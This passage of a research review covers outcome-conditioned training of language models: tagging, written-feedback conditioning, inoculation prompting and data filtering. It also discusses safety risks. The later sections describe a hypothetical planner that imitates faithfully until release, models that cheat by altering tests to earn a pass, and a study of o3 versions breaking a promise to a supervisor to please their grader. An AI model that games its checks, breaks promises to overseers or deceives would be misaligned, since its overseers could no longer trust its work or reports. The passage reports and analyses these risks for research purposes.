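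Capping the weights makes them less noisy and also limits the influence of luck. If we cap exp(result) at 2.72, the weight of a +1 line, the winning big gamble counts no more than a safe choice, and the losing lines still have almost no weight. This is nearly the same as filtering at +1, and the average improves from −4.75 to −1.38. The cap in AWR was meant to keep training stable, but it may also limit the influence of luck.

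The methods also differ in when someone has to choose the goal. With a conditioned model, the user can change the request at any time. Luo and colleagues' model, for example, can take a different piece of desired feedback with each prompt. A filtered or weighted model has one goal built into it, so changing the threshold, the reward or β means training again, but the user doesn't have to search for a target that works.

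### Language models that learn from their own successes

Developers often apply filtering to a language model's own output. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the correct attempts. Whether this counts as reinforcement learning is partly a matter of definition. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says that fitting recorded actions is supervised learning even when the policy being trained collected them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats fine-tuning on filtered data as reward-weighted training that leaves out the failures. Both descriptions are accurate, because the model trains with the imitation loss but only on examples selected by their results.

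For the first step after collecting new attempts, the update is the same as the basic reinforcement learning update with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The two differ as the model moves away from the version that made the attempts. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the relationship. Let u be the new model's probability of an attempt divided by the old model's, and let R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The new model's success rate is the average of u × R over the old model's attempts. Since u is never less than 1 + log u,

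new success rate ≥ average of (1 + log u) × R

On the right side, training can change only the log-probability of the successful attempts, so fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the success rate.

At the start, u is 1 and the bound is exact, but it can become loose as the model improves. Suppose the old model solved a problem once in a hundred attempts, always with the same answer, and the new model gives that answer every time. The new model's success rate is 1, but the bound is only 0.01 × (1 + log 100), or about 0.056. A loose bound does no harm if the model can learn every problem perfectly. But if getting better at one problem makes the model worse at another, maximising the bound can favour the wrong problem.

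A 2025 method by Qin and Springenberg tries to tighten the bound by multiplying each example's weight by a ratio like u, kept within set limits (*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2025). The benefit seems small. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a competing method, tested Qin and Springenberg's on mathematics problems. With filtered data, it averaged 31.86, compared with 30.28 for ordinary fine-tuning. In another set of tests, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some benchmarks.

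### Learning from failures as well

Reinforcement learning methods usually also make failed attempts less likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training models to reason, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get its weight. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, whereas filtering would use 1 and 0. Some versions of GRPO also rescale the weights.

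When the current model generates the attempts, both sets of weights change it in the same direction on average, because the effect of subtracting a constant from every reward cancels out over many attempts. The subtraction mainly makes the updates less noisy, and it stops the model from training on problems it already solves every time.

Including failures in training matters more when a model takes many training steps on the same batch. A filtered learner stops improving once it matches the mix of successes in that batch. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, training without failures keeps the model closer to the policy that produced the data, which limits its progress until it makes new attempts.

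Negative weights can ruin a model if training continues on old failures. The model can always lower its loss by making a failed attempt even less likely, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Each halving of that probability reduces the loss by the same amount. Filtering is more stable because it uses only positive weights, so the loss has a minimum.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to get some of the benefit without negative weights. It trains on correct answers and weights each by 1 minus the model's current chance of solving the problem. The weight is 0.1 for a problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time and 0.9 for one it solves 10 per cent of the time.

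Conditioning can use failures too. In Luo and colleagues' first experiments, their feedback-conditioned model matched or beat both filtered fine-tuning and GRPO. The model can also learn from mixed comments, such as "correct, but too long", whereas a filter would have to either accept or reject the answer.

Some developers use filtering first and reinforcement learning afterwards. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes training agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. In each round, the researchers add newly verified successful trajectories to the training set and fine-tune again from the original model, so errors from earlier rounds don't build up. They then switch to reinforcement learning in working computer environments to get past a plateau.

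Reinforcement learning may also generalise better to new situations, although the evidence often compares it with training on ordinary demonstrations rather than filtered attempts. *Physical AI* reports a simulator study of OpenVLA, a robot model that follows written instructions. Reinforcement learning generalised better than supervised fine-tuning when the researchers changed what the instructions referred to or how the robot had to carry out the task. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers changed only the scene's appearance.

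## What has outcome labelling achieved in language models?

Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same language-model tasks in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained small models from scratch on web text and code that contained insults, private details and untidy programming. They wanted the models to learn from this material without reproducing it.

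"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares plain next-token prediction with five other methods: filtering, reward-weighted regression, advantage-weighted regression, unlikelihood training and labelling. *Unlikelihood training* uses the normal loss on acceptable text and trains the model to make each token of the remaining text less probable. Labelling is outcome conditioning with two outcomes, and it puts a tag for one of them in front of each piece of text.

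Each task had an automatic scorer. For toxicity, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was rude or abusive. For the other tasks, programs counted personal details (such as email addresses) or violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens, both very small numbers by today's standards.

### Tagging step by step

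1. A program splits each document into sentences, or each code file into lines.
2. The scorer rates every sentence or line.
3. The program puts a "good" tag in front of those that reach a threshold and a "bad" tag in front of the rest. The tags are two new tokens in the vocabulary.
4. The model trains on the tagged text with the ordinary loss.
5. To use the model, the program supplies a good tag and lets the model continue.

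The model also learns to predict the tags, so after one good sentence it could produce a bad tag and then a bad sentence. The remedy described in Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), is to set the probability of the bad tag to zero while the model writes.

Tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents. If one sentence in a long article is abusive, tagging the whole article as bad mislabels all the other sentences.

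The tag has to come before the sentence, like the result in the reordered logbook, because the model can use only the text before the words it is writing. If the tag comes last, the model learns to predict the tag from the sentence, but it still writes abusive sentences as often as they appear in the data. It would also use the tag at the end of one sentence to predict the next sentence. End tags can help a model choose the draft most likely to earn a good tag, but this requires writing several drafts for every answer.

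### Results of the comparison

The average toxicity of the model's output, as measured by the classifier, was 0.0141 with plain training and 0.0011 with tagging. With tagging, it was still falling when training ended.

Filtering was the strongest alternative to tagging, and it did better on code style. But on personal details and code it reduced general ability more than any other method, as measured by how far the model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Filtering kept only the best quarter of the documents and repeated them to train on the same number of tokens, so the model saw each one about four times.

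The two weighted methods made the output only slightly cleaner and considerably reduced general ability. It isn't clear why. Weak weighting may be part of the reason, because the toxicity reward runs from −1 to 0, so with β = 1 a certainly toxic sentence would still have 37 per cent of the weight of a clean one. But the researchers tuned β, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little for the other two tasks.

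In another test, a separate language model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. After ten rounds, the tagged models still did up to ten times better than the plain ones at avoiding toxicity and personal details, although their output kept getting worse as the search went on.

Tagging from the start worked better than correcting the model later. The model trained with tags throughout produced 1.3 personal details per 1,000 characters. Models that began with ordinary training produced 1.8 when feedback was added for the second half of training, and 2.3 when it was added only for the last tenth.

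The same scorers assigned the tags and evaluated the results, so a model could do well by learning which faults the scorers fail to detect. The tagged model also solved fewer problems than the plain one on a test of whether code works. Filtering and both weighted methods did at least as well as tagging on that test.

These labels avoid the logbook's main problem because a scorer judges the sentence itself, so a bad sentence cannot get a good label through a lucky result. However, the labels do not record what happened when somebody read the text or ran it.

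### Quality labels at several training stages

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used labels to make models more capable. A judge model rates each document on five qualities, including expertise and accuracy, and writes a critique of one or two sentences. The training program then puts either an overall label, from "low" to "high", or the critique in front of the document. When people use the trained model, they request high quality in the prompt, in the same form as in training.

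The table gives average benchmark scores for models with 7.5 billion parameters.

| Stage | Plain training | With labels or critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch, labels | 43.1 | 48.7 |
| Continued pretraining, labels | 46.8 | 53.1 |
| Continued pretraining, critiques | 49.6 | 55.7 |

The plain model's score is higher in the last row because the researchers let it use the critiques as prompts too. On three sets of fine-tuning data, labels raised the average by only 0.8 to 1.7 points, probably because developers had already selected those examples for quality.

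In tests of continued training on mathematics and code, a model trained with labels did about as well as one trained without them when the prompt contained no label. The gain therefore comes from using a label to ask for good text, as one would expect from outcome conditioning.

Labelling only the mathematics and code in a general training mixture, which made up 15 per cent of it, gave almost the same average score as labelling all of it. By the paper's approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes two. The judge uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so labelling a document takes about 13 per cent as much compute as training on it once. Labelling 15 per cent of the data therefore adds about 2 per cent to the training compute, excluding the compute needed to write the critiques. Cui and colleagues found that labelled training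 could reach the same scores with up to 2.8 times less compute, even when they counted the judge's work.

Some scores fell when the researchers continued training a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens. Compared with plain training, labels raised its score on one programming test by 10.3 points and lowered it on another by 4.7. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 92.1 to 78.3 after plain training and to 87.5 after labelled training, so the labels reduced the loss but did not prevent it. The paper suggests that a judge's criteria may not capture what makes code good if they were designed for general text.

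### Written feedback

Luo and colleagues built a model that takes a full comment, rather than a quality label, as its request. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages.

In the offline stage, the model answers each problem eight times. The researchers keep the problems that got both right and wrong answers, pick one of each, and have another model, GPT-5-nano, comment on both. They then train the first model to produce each answer from the problem and the comment on it.

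In the online stage, the program prompts the model for an answer that will receive a favourable comment. GPT-5-nano comments on the answer, and the model trains to produce that answer given the actual comment. A poor answer thus becomes a training example of how to get an unfavourable comment, as in upside-down reinforcement learning.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
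| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The offline stage alone did slightly worse than filtering, which checked whether answers were correct. With both stages, the method did best, but the margin was too small to show that it was better.

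The researchers also tried the opposite order, training the model to write the comment after reading the answer. Its mathematics score fell to 9.1, well below its score before training. This model was trained only to criticise answers, not to solve problems, so the order of comment and answer was not the only difference. Still, the result shows that learning to judge answers does not necessarily improve a model's own answers.

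In the online stage, when comments praised brevity, the model wrote shorter answers to fit the praise, trained on those answers, and then wrote even shorter ones. Leaving out requests about length stopped this. In their survey of such methods, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also warn that models may learn to follow comments that are wrong.

### A bad mode on request

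A model that has learned which answers earn bad labels can produce such answers for any user who requests them. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Luo and colleagues' model got 68.5 per cent right when the prompt requested a favourable comment, but only 17.1 per cent when it requested a comment calling the answer incoherent and incomplete. The original model had scored 63.8 per cent. Training on bad answers did not prevent the model from improving under the favourable prompt, but it also made it possible to prompt the model into performing far worse than the original.

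Korbak and colleagues' models also tended to write toxic text after a bad tag. How toxic that text is depends on the threshold between the tags. The researchers gave the good tag to only about the safest 5 per cent of sentences, so the bad tag covered mostly harmless text. A perfect imitator's output across both tags must average out to the toxicity of plain imitation, 0.0141, so its output after the bad tag would average about 0.015. If the bad tag had covered only the worst 2 per cent of sentences, and these contained nearly all the toxicity, that average would be about 0.7.

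A company that runs a model on its own servers can block the bad tag or delete it from the vocabulary. This is harder when the labels are ordinary words, as in Cui and colleagues' method, or whole sentences, as in Luo and colleagues'. Blocking a label still leaves the knowledge in the model's weights.

A model can reveal that knowledge under a different prompt. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) trained a small model never to produce certain passwords after the word "regular", then to produce most of them after the word "reverse". After "reverse", the model also gave the remaining passwords up to 13 per cent more probability per token than guessing would, although it had seen them only as text to avoid. The effect was small and appeared only when he froze half of the network for part of the training. Roger expects that outcome-conditioned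 models could leak such text more simply, by giving too little weight to the requested outcome.

### Inoculation

*Inoculation* uses a separate mode to keep unwanted behaviour out of normal use. Developers train a model on examples of the behaviour paired with an instruction to produce it, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. Without the instruction, this model answered other requests in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model used normal capitalisation but still often answered in Spanish.

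The loss may explain this. Suppose the model would normally answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time. A Spanish example then has a penalty of 4.61 and changes the model a lot. With the instruction, the model might already answer in Spanish 95 per cent of the time, so the penalty is only 0.05. In a simple choice between two outputs, the size of the change is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the recorded output, which falls here from 0.99 to 0.05. Capitals are still unlikely, so the model learns them.

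Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation, and their tests support it, because instructions that didn't describe the behaviour had little effect. A result from Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fits too. If the instruction brings out more of a trait than the training calls for, training reduces the trait, and the model can end up with less of it than it had at the start.

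Inoculation may be most useful against *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on three data sets that have this effect, one of which contained only odd tastes in art, music and literature, and added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. When tested without the instruction, the models rarely gave misaligned answers. They still wrote insecure code, though, probably because the instruction described general malice, not the coding fault.

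Inoculation may have worked better than Enkhbayar's warnings because the inoculation instruction is part of the prompt, whereas his model learned to write the warnings itself.

### How far the behaviour leaks

Inoculated behaviour is easy to bring back. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about the kind of code an inoculated model writes could still make it give misaligned answers on subjects other than code.

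O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to separate the modes more firmly with an invented word, a new token that has no previous associations and that developers can stop a model from producing. But the word can't work as an inoculation until the model has learned what it means.

They therefore trained a model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave in a special mode, named with the invented word, and behave well everywhere else. After a round of ordinary conversations, they fine-tuned the model on dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice, with a system prompt that placed it in that mode. They then tested it without the invented word, sometimes with a prompt that placed it in a mode with a similar everyday name.

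| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic documents | 49% | 41% |
| Invented word learned, no cue | 21% | 17% |
| The same model, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same model, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same model, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

About a fifth of the model's answers to the advice questions were risky even with no cue. In "quarantine mode", it gave risky advice as often as a model without inoculation. All four prompts had produced almost no misalignment before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, so the cues brought out what the model had learned from that advice.

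Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about equally well on other misalignment, and it needed no synthetic documents. The invented word didn't work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model, had mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter model, and worked less well when the researchers used many more documents. Documents in which the special mode only made an AI talk about baking also reduced misalignment, though by less. Some of the benefit may therefore come from teaching the model that the word marks a separate context, regardless of how the documents say an AI behaves in it.

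The invented word did work better than inoculation prompting in one reinforcement learning test, which rewarded the model for risky advice. With the broadest set of documents, misalignment outside the special mode stayed close to zero in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. But when the researchers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, those instructions became a cue for misbehaviour.

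### Labelling or removal

If the training data never include the unwanted material, the model doesn't learn a mode of producing it that could later be triggered. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by training models to know as little medicine as possible while still knowing related subjects such as biology. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens, including short phrases in documents on other subjects. In the strictest version, they replaced these tokens with a blank and left them out of the loss.

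The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead reduced the equivalent compute by a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

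Anyone with the weights can still teach the filtered model medicine. The researchers compared filtering with *unlearning*, in which a model learns the subject and later training tries to erase it. The filtered model needed about 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned one to catch up with an unfiltered model. A labelled model would need much less teaching, because it has already learned the material in full.

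A model that knows no medicine can still learn to recognise medical questions. After training to refuse such questions, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Filtering training data may work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. Rathi and Radford note that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. They suggest that their model could identify medical questions because it had never trained on the words in them, whereas the words in toxic text also appear in harmless text. Their filtered models were also worse at telling branches of medicine apart, so it would be hard to make such a model refuse questions about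 one branch and answer those about another.

It is difficult to teach a model to recognise insecure code without also teaching it to write such code. A model that has never seen insecure code would probably be poor at finding flaws in other people's programs. A model trained on labelled examples could help find those flaws, but it could also write insecure code for anyone who supplied the label.

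## Is a learner that responds to consequences harder to keep safe?

A plain imitator copies the gambler's losing bets because results don't affect which action it chooses. Ignoring results loses money in gambling, but it could be an advantage in a powerful AI system. In many of the worst scenarios, a system deceives people, gathers resources or resists being switched off because doing so helps it achieve some result. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that a consequence-blind model has no such reason to do these things, since they are useful only for their effects.

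### The case for imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had such control. A system that gained control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and training pushes the system towards good imitation.

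A more modest argument concerns smaller harms. An imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator would not do, whereas reinforcement learning may find a harmful way to earn reward that no demonstrator would use. Suppose the gambler could also rob the till but never did. A perfect imitator would give robbery a probability of zero, but a reinforcement learner that tries it once will find that it earns more than "safe". An imitator can still cause harm by mistake, as when a causally confused clone hits a pedestrian.

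Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve some component inside the imitator starting to pursue its own aims. One objection is that people plan, so a model that predicts people must contain a planner, and taking over the world might serve that planner's goal. They reply that the planner's output is only a step in a calculation, so if it plans to send an email, no email is sent as a result.

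Another objection is that a planner inside the network could understand that it is in training, imitate perfectly until release and then act on its own goals. Cohen and Hutter think training would remove such a planner. The network would also need a part that works out what a human would do, and during training the planner's only useful job would be to approve that part's every answer. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should put the planner's parameters to better use. They accept that this argument is not conclusive. They also argue that nothing in imitation training would lead the planner to believe that its outputs affect the outside world. That second argument seems weaker for language models, whose training text includes many accounts of how people train and use such models.

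The extinction argument also compares one imitator with one human, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, day and night, and no human has ever been in that position. The argument also doesn't cover most ordinary harms, such as fraud, because many humans have committed them.

### Power-seekers in the data, and models in the data

People seek power, and a model that imitates them will write and act accordingly. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes the model from the character it is simulating, and notes that such actions are aimed at gaining power for the character. This distinction helps predict what the model will do under a different prompt, but it doesn't reduce the harm the character can do.

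The case for imitation also assumes that the demonstrators are human, but more and more text comes from models. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studied what happens when models train repeatedly on model output. The quality, diversity and political lean of the text all shifted. Depending on the lean of the original human data, the training loop could amplify a bias, reduce it or reverse it. These shifts can happen without a model aiming for them, so drift alone is not evidence of a hidden goal. But when an imitator learns partly from an earlier model's text, we can no longer rule out a behavior just because no human would do it. If reinforcement learning taught the earlier model a harmful trick, a later model can pick it up by imitation.

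### Testing for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (HI-ADS), devised simple tests of whether a learning method exploits its influence on its own future data. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that the learner itself causes. They call an incentive hidden if the learner would do better by following it but does not learn to. The tests are also called HI-ADS.

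In the prisoner's dilemma test, the learner's reward depends on its previous move and its present one:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the present round, but a learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the learner to optimize only for the present round, so it passes the test if it defects.

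Ordinary training methods almost always passed. Many failures came from *population-based training*, which trains several copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Copies that happen to cooperate earn more over time, so the selection step spreads cooperation even though each copy's own training discourages it. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more likely. The same thing happened in a prediction-only version, where a bad guess about one number made another easier to predict at the next step.

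One method failed even without selection among copies. It estimated each move's value by averaging the immediate rewards that had followed it, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The cause is a confounder like the one that misleads driving clones. The learner usually repeats its last move, so most of its data on cooperation come from rounds that follow cooperation, where the reward is 0. Most of its data on defection come from rounds that follow defection, where the reward is −0.5. Cooperation can then look about as good as defection, although switching to defection would bring a higher immediate reward.

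Krueger and colleagues reduced the failures by moving each learner to a different copy of the game after every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This worked in both tests, with some exceptions in small populations. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster.

These results matter for imitation because the loss is only one part of how developers produce a model. Suppose a company trains ten language models by plain imitation, releases them all, and keeps the one whose users return most often. The company has then selected a model by the consequences of its outputs, even though the training of each model ignored them. Running the test on a finished language model is harder, because someone has to tell the model what counts as a reward, and a model that cooperates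 may only be imitating people who plan ahead.

### How far a request can multiply a rare harm

Outcome conditioning gives up some of an imitator's protection, and for a single decision one can calculate how much. Harm and the requested outcome can't occur together more often than harm occurs at all, so

p(harm | outcome) = p(harm and outcome) / p(outcome) ≤ p(harm) / p(outcome)

Suppose a learner is trained on a record of 100,000 days of trading, ten of which involve illegal price manipulation, and a user asks it for a profit that traders made on only 1,000 of those days. In the worst case, all ten days with manipulation are among the 1,000, and the share of days with manipulation rises from 0.01 per cent in the full record to 1 per cent in the 1,000. This hundredfold increase is the largest that a request for a one-in-a-hundred outcome can cause. If four of the ten are among the 1,000, the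 increase is fortyfold. If manipulation is unrelated to profit, the share stays about the same.

This describes the record, and a model that acts can do worse than the record. No line in the logbook that ended in +5 also ended in −15, yet a model asked for +5 loses 15 half the time. The limit has to apply to the actions instead. In the formula for the conditioned policy, p(R | s, a) is at most 1, so

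p(a | s, R) ≤ p(a | s) / p(R | s)

Conditioning on an outcome R makes no action more than 1/p(R | s) times as likely, and the same limit applies to any harm the actions cause. In the logbook, −15 and +5 each follow one choice in six, so conditioning on +5 can make −15 at most six times as likely. The upper limit on the chance of −15 is therefore 1, and the true chance is one half.

The limit fails if the recorded actions depended on something the model can't see. The gambler with foresight never loses 15, so the limit on that harm is zero. But a model that copies the winning bets without the foresight loses 15 half the time.

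Long tasks are a problem too, because bad luck can make a modest request extreme. Suppose a courier's usual road is open on 99 days out of 100, and on those days any route gets the parcel there on time. When the road is closed, the courier can be on time only by driving along the pavement, which the recorded couriers did on one such day in a thousand, or one day in 100,000 overall. A request for punctual delivery is modest at the outset, since 99 per cent of recorded deliveries were punctual. But every courier in the record who was punctual when the road was closed took the pavement, so the model takes it every time the road is closed. It therefore drives on the pavement on one day in 100, a thousand times as often as the couriers did. The limit for a single decision still holds, but p(R | s) is now the chance of punctuality once the road has closed, which is one in a thousand.

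A Decision Transformer can get into the same position when its target rises after a loss.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a method with the same limit in a paper presented in 2016. A *quantilizer* ranks the possible actions by expected reward, then picks at random from the top share q of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, states that choosing from the top 1 per cent has at most 100 times the expected cost of following the base distribution. Among all strategies with that guarantee, quantilization has the highest expected reward. Plain imitation is the case q = 1, and as q approaches zero the quantilizer picks the best action in the distribution.

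*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. Conditioning on a particular result does not always produce one, because a quantilizer ranks actions by their average results. In the logbook, a quantilizer with q = 1/3 always plays safe, but a model asked for +5 does not. Both stay within their limits, which cap the increase in harm but don't ensure that anyone benefits.

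How much safety the limit provides also depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The apple taken is very likely to be safe, but the paper then asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Web text is not obviously safe enough to serve as one.

Prompts can drastically weaken the limit on harm. Ryan Carey points out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a language model can count as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. If that probability is one in a billion, the limit on harm is a billion times the original rate. Much of a prompt's improbability is harmless, since any particular question about gardening is also very unlikely, but the guarantee weakens by the same amount whether the improbability is harmless or dangerous.

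*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when quantilization is the best choice. Suppose true performance is the reward the designer wrote down plus an unstated part, such as a penalty for causing a market crash. If the unstated part is never positive and lowers the demonstrators' average performance by k, it lowers a quantilizer's by at most k/q. For example, if the demonstrators lose 0.01 this way, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 loses at most 1.

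If the unstated part can also be positive without limit, only imitation still has a guarantee. For example, half the demonstrations might do enormous unstated good and the other half enormous unstated harm. These effects would average zero, but selecting by the written reward could keep only the harmful half.

Carey tested this by filtering demonstrations with a deliberately flawed reward. In Hopper, the flawed reward measured how far the robot leaned instead of how well it hopped, so a reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. In MountainCar, the flawed reward was distance to the right. In a pinball game, it was a score that a player could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

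The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on true performance in all three tasks, and their mild selection on a flawed reward did much less damage than full optimisation. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applies only to Pinball, so the theory did not predict where the method would help.

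### Reported success

A request can refer only to what the record contains, and the record may be wrong. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. You can ask a model to predict a world in which the camera shows the diamond, but in some of those worlds a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens.

The problem is worse when the requested result is hard to achieve. Suppose one attempt at a programming task in 1,000 succeeds, and one in 100 fails but passes the tests because the programmer altered them. Of every 1,000 attempts, 11 are then labelled "passed", and 10 of those are fakes. A model asked for a pass will cheat 91 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in the record. This is the largest increase the limit allows, because altering the tests always produces the label. If only one attempt in 100,000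 succeeds and programmers cheat at the same rate, the model cheats 99.9 per cent of the time.

A separate check can help. If an inspector catches 99 per cent of the fakes, and the user asks for attempts that passed both the tests and the inspection, the share of fakes falls from 91 to 9 per cent. However, this assumes that altering the tests doesn't also help to fool the inspector, and a learner that can get around one check can often get around another.

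*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a small trial that shows how a model can satisfy the wording of a request. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems act as people intend. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. Given the same title presented as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote that the report contained a full solution. The new prompt produced a stronger claim, but nobody could tell from the output whether the text was also the model's best attempt at the problem.

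### Strange explanations

A predictor that receives an unlikely request has to infer what kind of world would contain it, and having more information lets it rule out the ordinary explanations, which leaves the strange ones. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of its first author, Evan Hubinger, moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to be near his family, but one trained on the fact that he grew up there might infer that there was an earthquake.

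Suppose someone asks a model for a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated today. A well-informed model may assign a very low probability to human researchers having just produced one, and a higher probability to the document being a joke or something a hostile AI wrote to deceive its readers. In the second case, a model that predicts accurately would write a document designed to deceive, even if it has no hostile aim of its own.

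This argument is speculative, since it assumes a model that reasons about the world behind a text much more thoroughly than GPT-3.5 did. The model might also settle on a harmless explanation, such as a world in which alignment research is further ahead. But as AIs write more of the world's text, a document needs to be less strange for the model to infer that an AI wrote it. The model would then imitate whatever it takes that AI to be like.

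The paper suggests supplying more evidence, such as reviews from reliable sources, or training on text marked with its date and web address so that a request can specify both. Requesting research from a later date makes great progress more plausible, but it also makes it more plausible that a powerful AI wrote the research. Requests close to what people already do avoid most of this difficulty, but the results will be limited to roughly what people can already achieve.

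### Compared with reinforcement learning

Some people think outcome conditioning is the safer way to get good results, because the goal comes from the request, while reinforcement learning shapes the entire network around one goal. Others reply that the danger comes from selecting strongly for a result, whatever the method. The mathematics partly supports this second view, because conditioning and reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty can produce the same policy.

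Even so, two policies can be equally far from the data on average and differ greatly in how they treat rare actions. Conditioning on a one-in-a-hundred outcome gives a divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6, and makes no action more than 100 times as likely. A different policy could take a one-in-a-billion action a tenth of the time, making it 100 million times as likely, with a divergence of only 1.75. The divergence is an average, so a large change to one rare action adds little to it.

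Whether penalised reinforcement learning reaches such a policy depends on the rewards and the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy makes no action more than exp(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.2 this factor is 148, which is a tighter limit than for a request for a one-in-a-thousand outcome. With β = 0.05 it is 485 million. Neither reinforcement learning without a penalty nor a request for a return that never occurs in the data has such a limit. Several rounds of conditioning and retraining can also far exceed the limit for one round.

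Reinforcement learning may also change what a model responds to. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to side with its grader, the program that scores its output. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two copies each of an early and a late version on invented documents. For each version, one copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how a model behaved, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate.

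In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not finish its task without breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended more on what it believed the grader wanted. It was not simply more dishonest, since it kept its promise more often than the early version when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also taught the models about conflicting preferences over harmless coding-style choices. Over the training run, the grader's preferences gained influence relative to those of users, company leaders and the law, while the outcomes of conflicts that did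 not involve the grader changed much less.

The increase was clear in some coding tests and mixed in others, and all of these results come from a single training run. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. But Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in separate models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. For one style choice, the grader's average influence on gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training.

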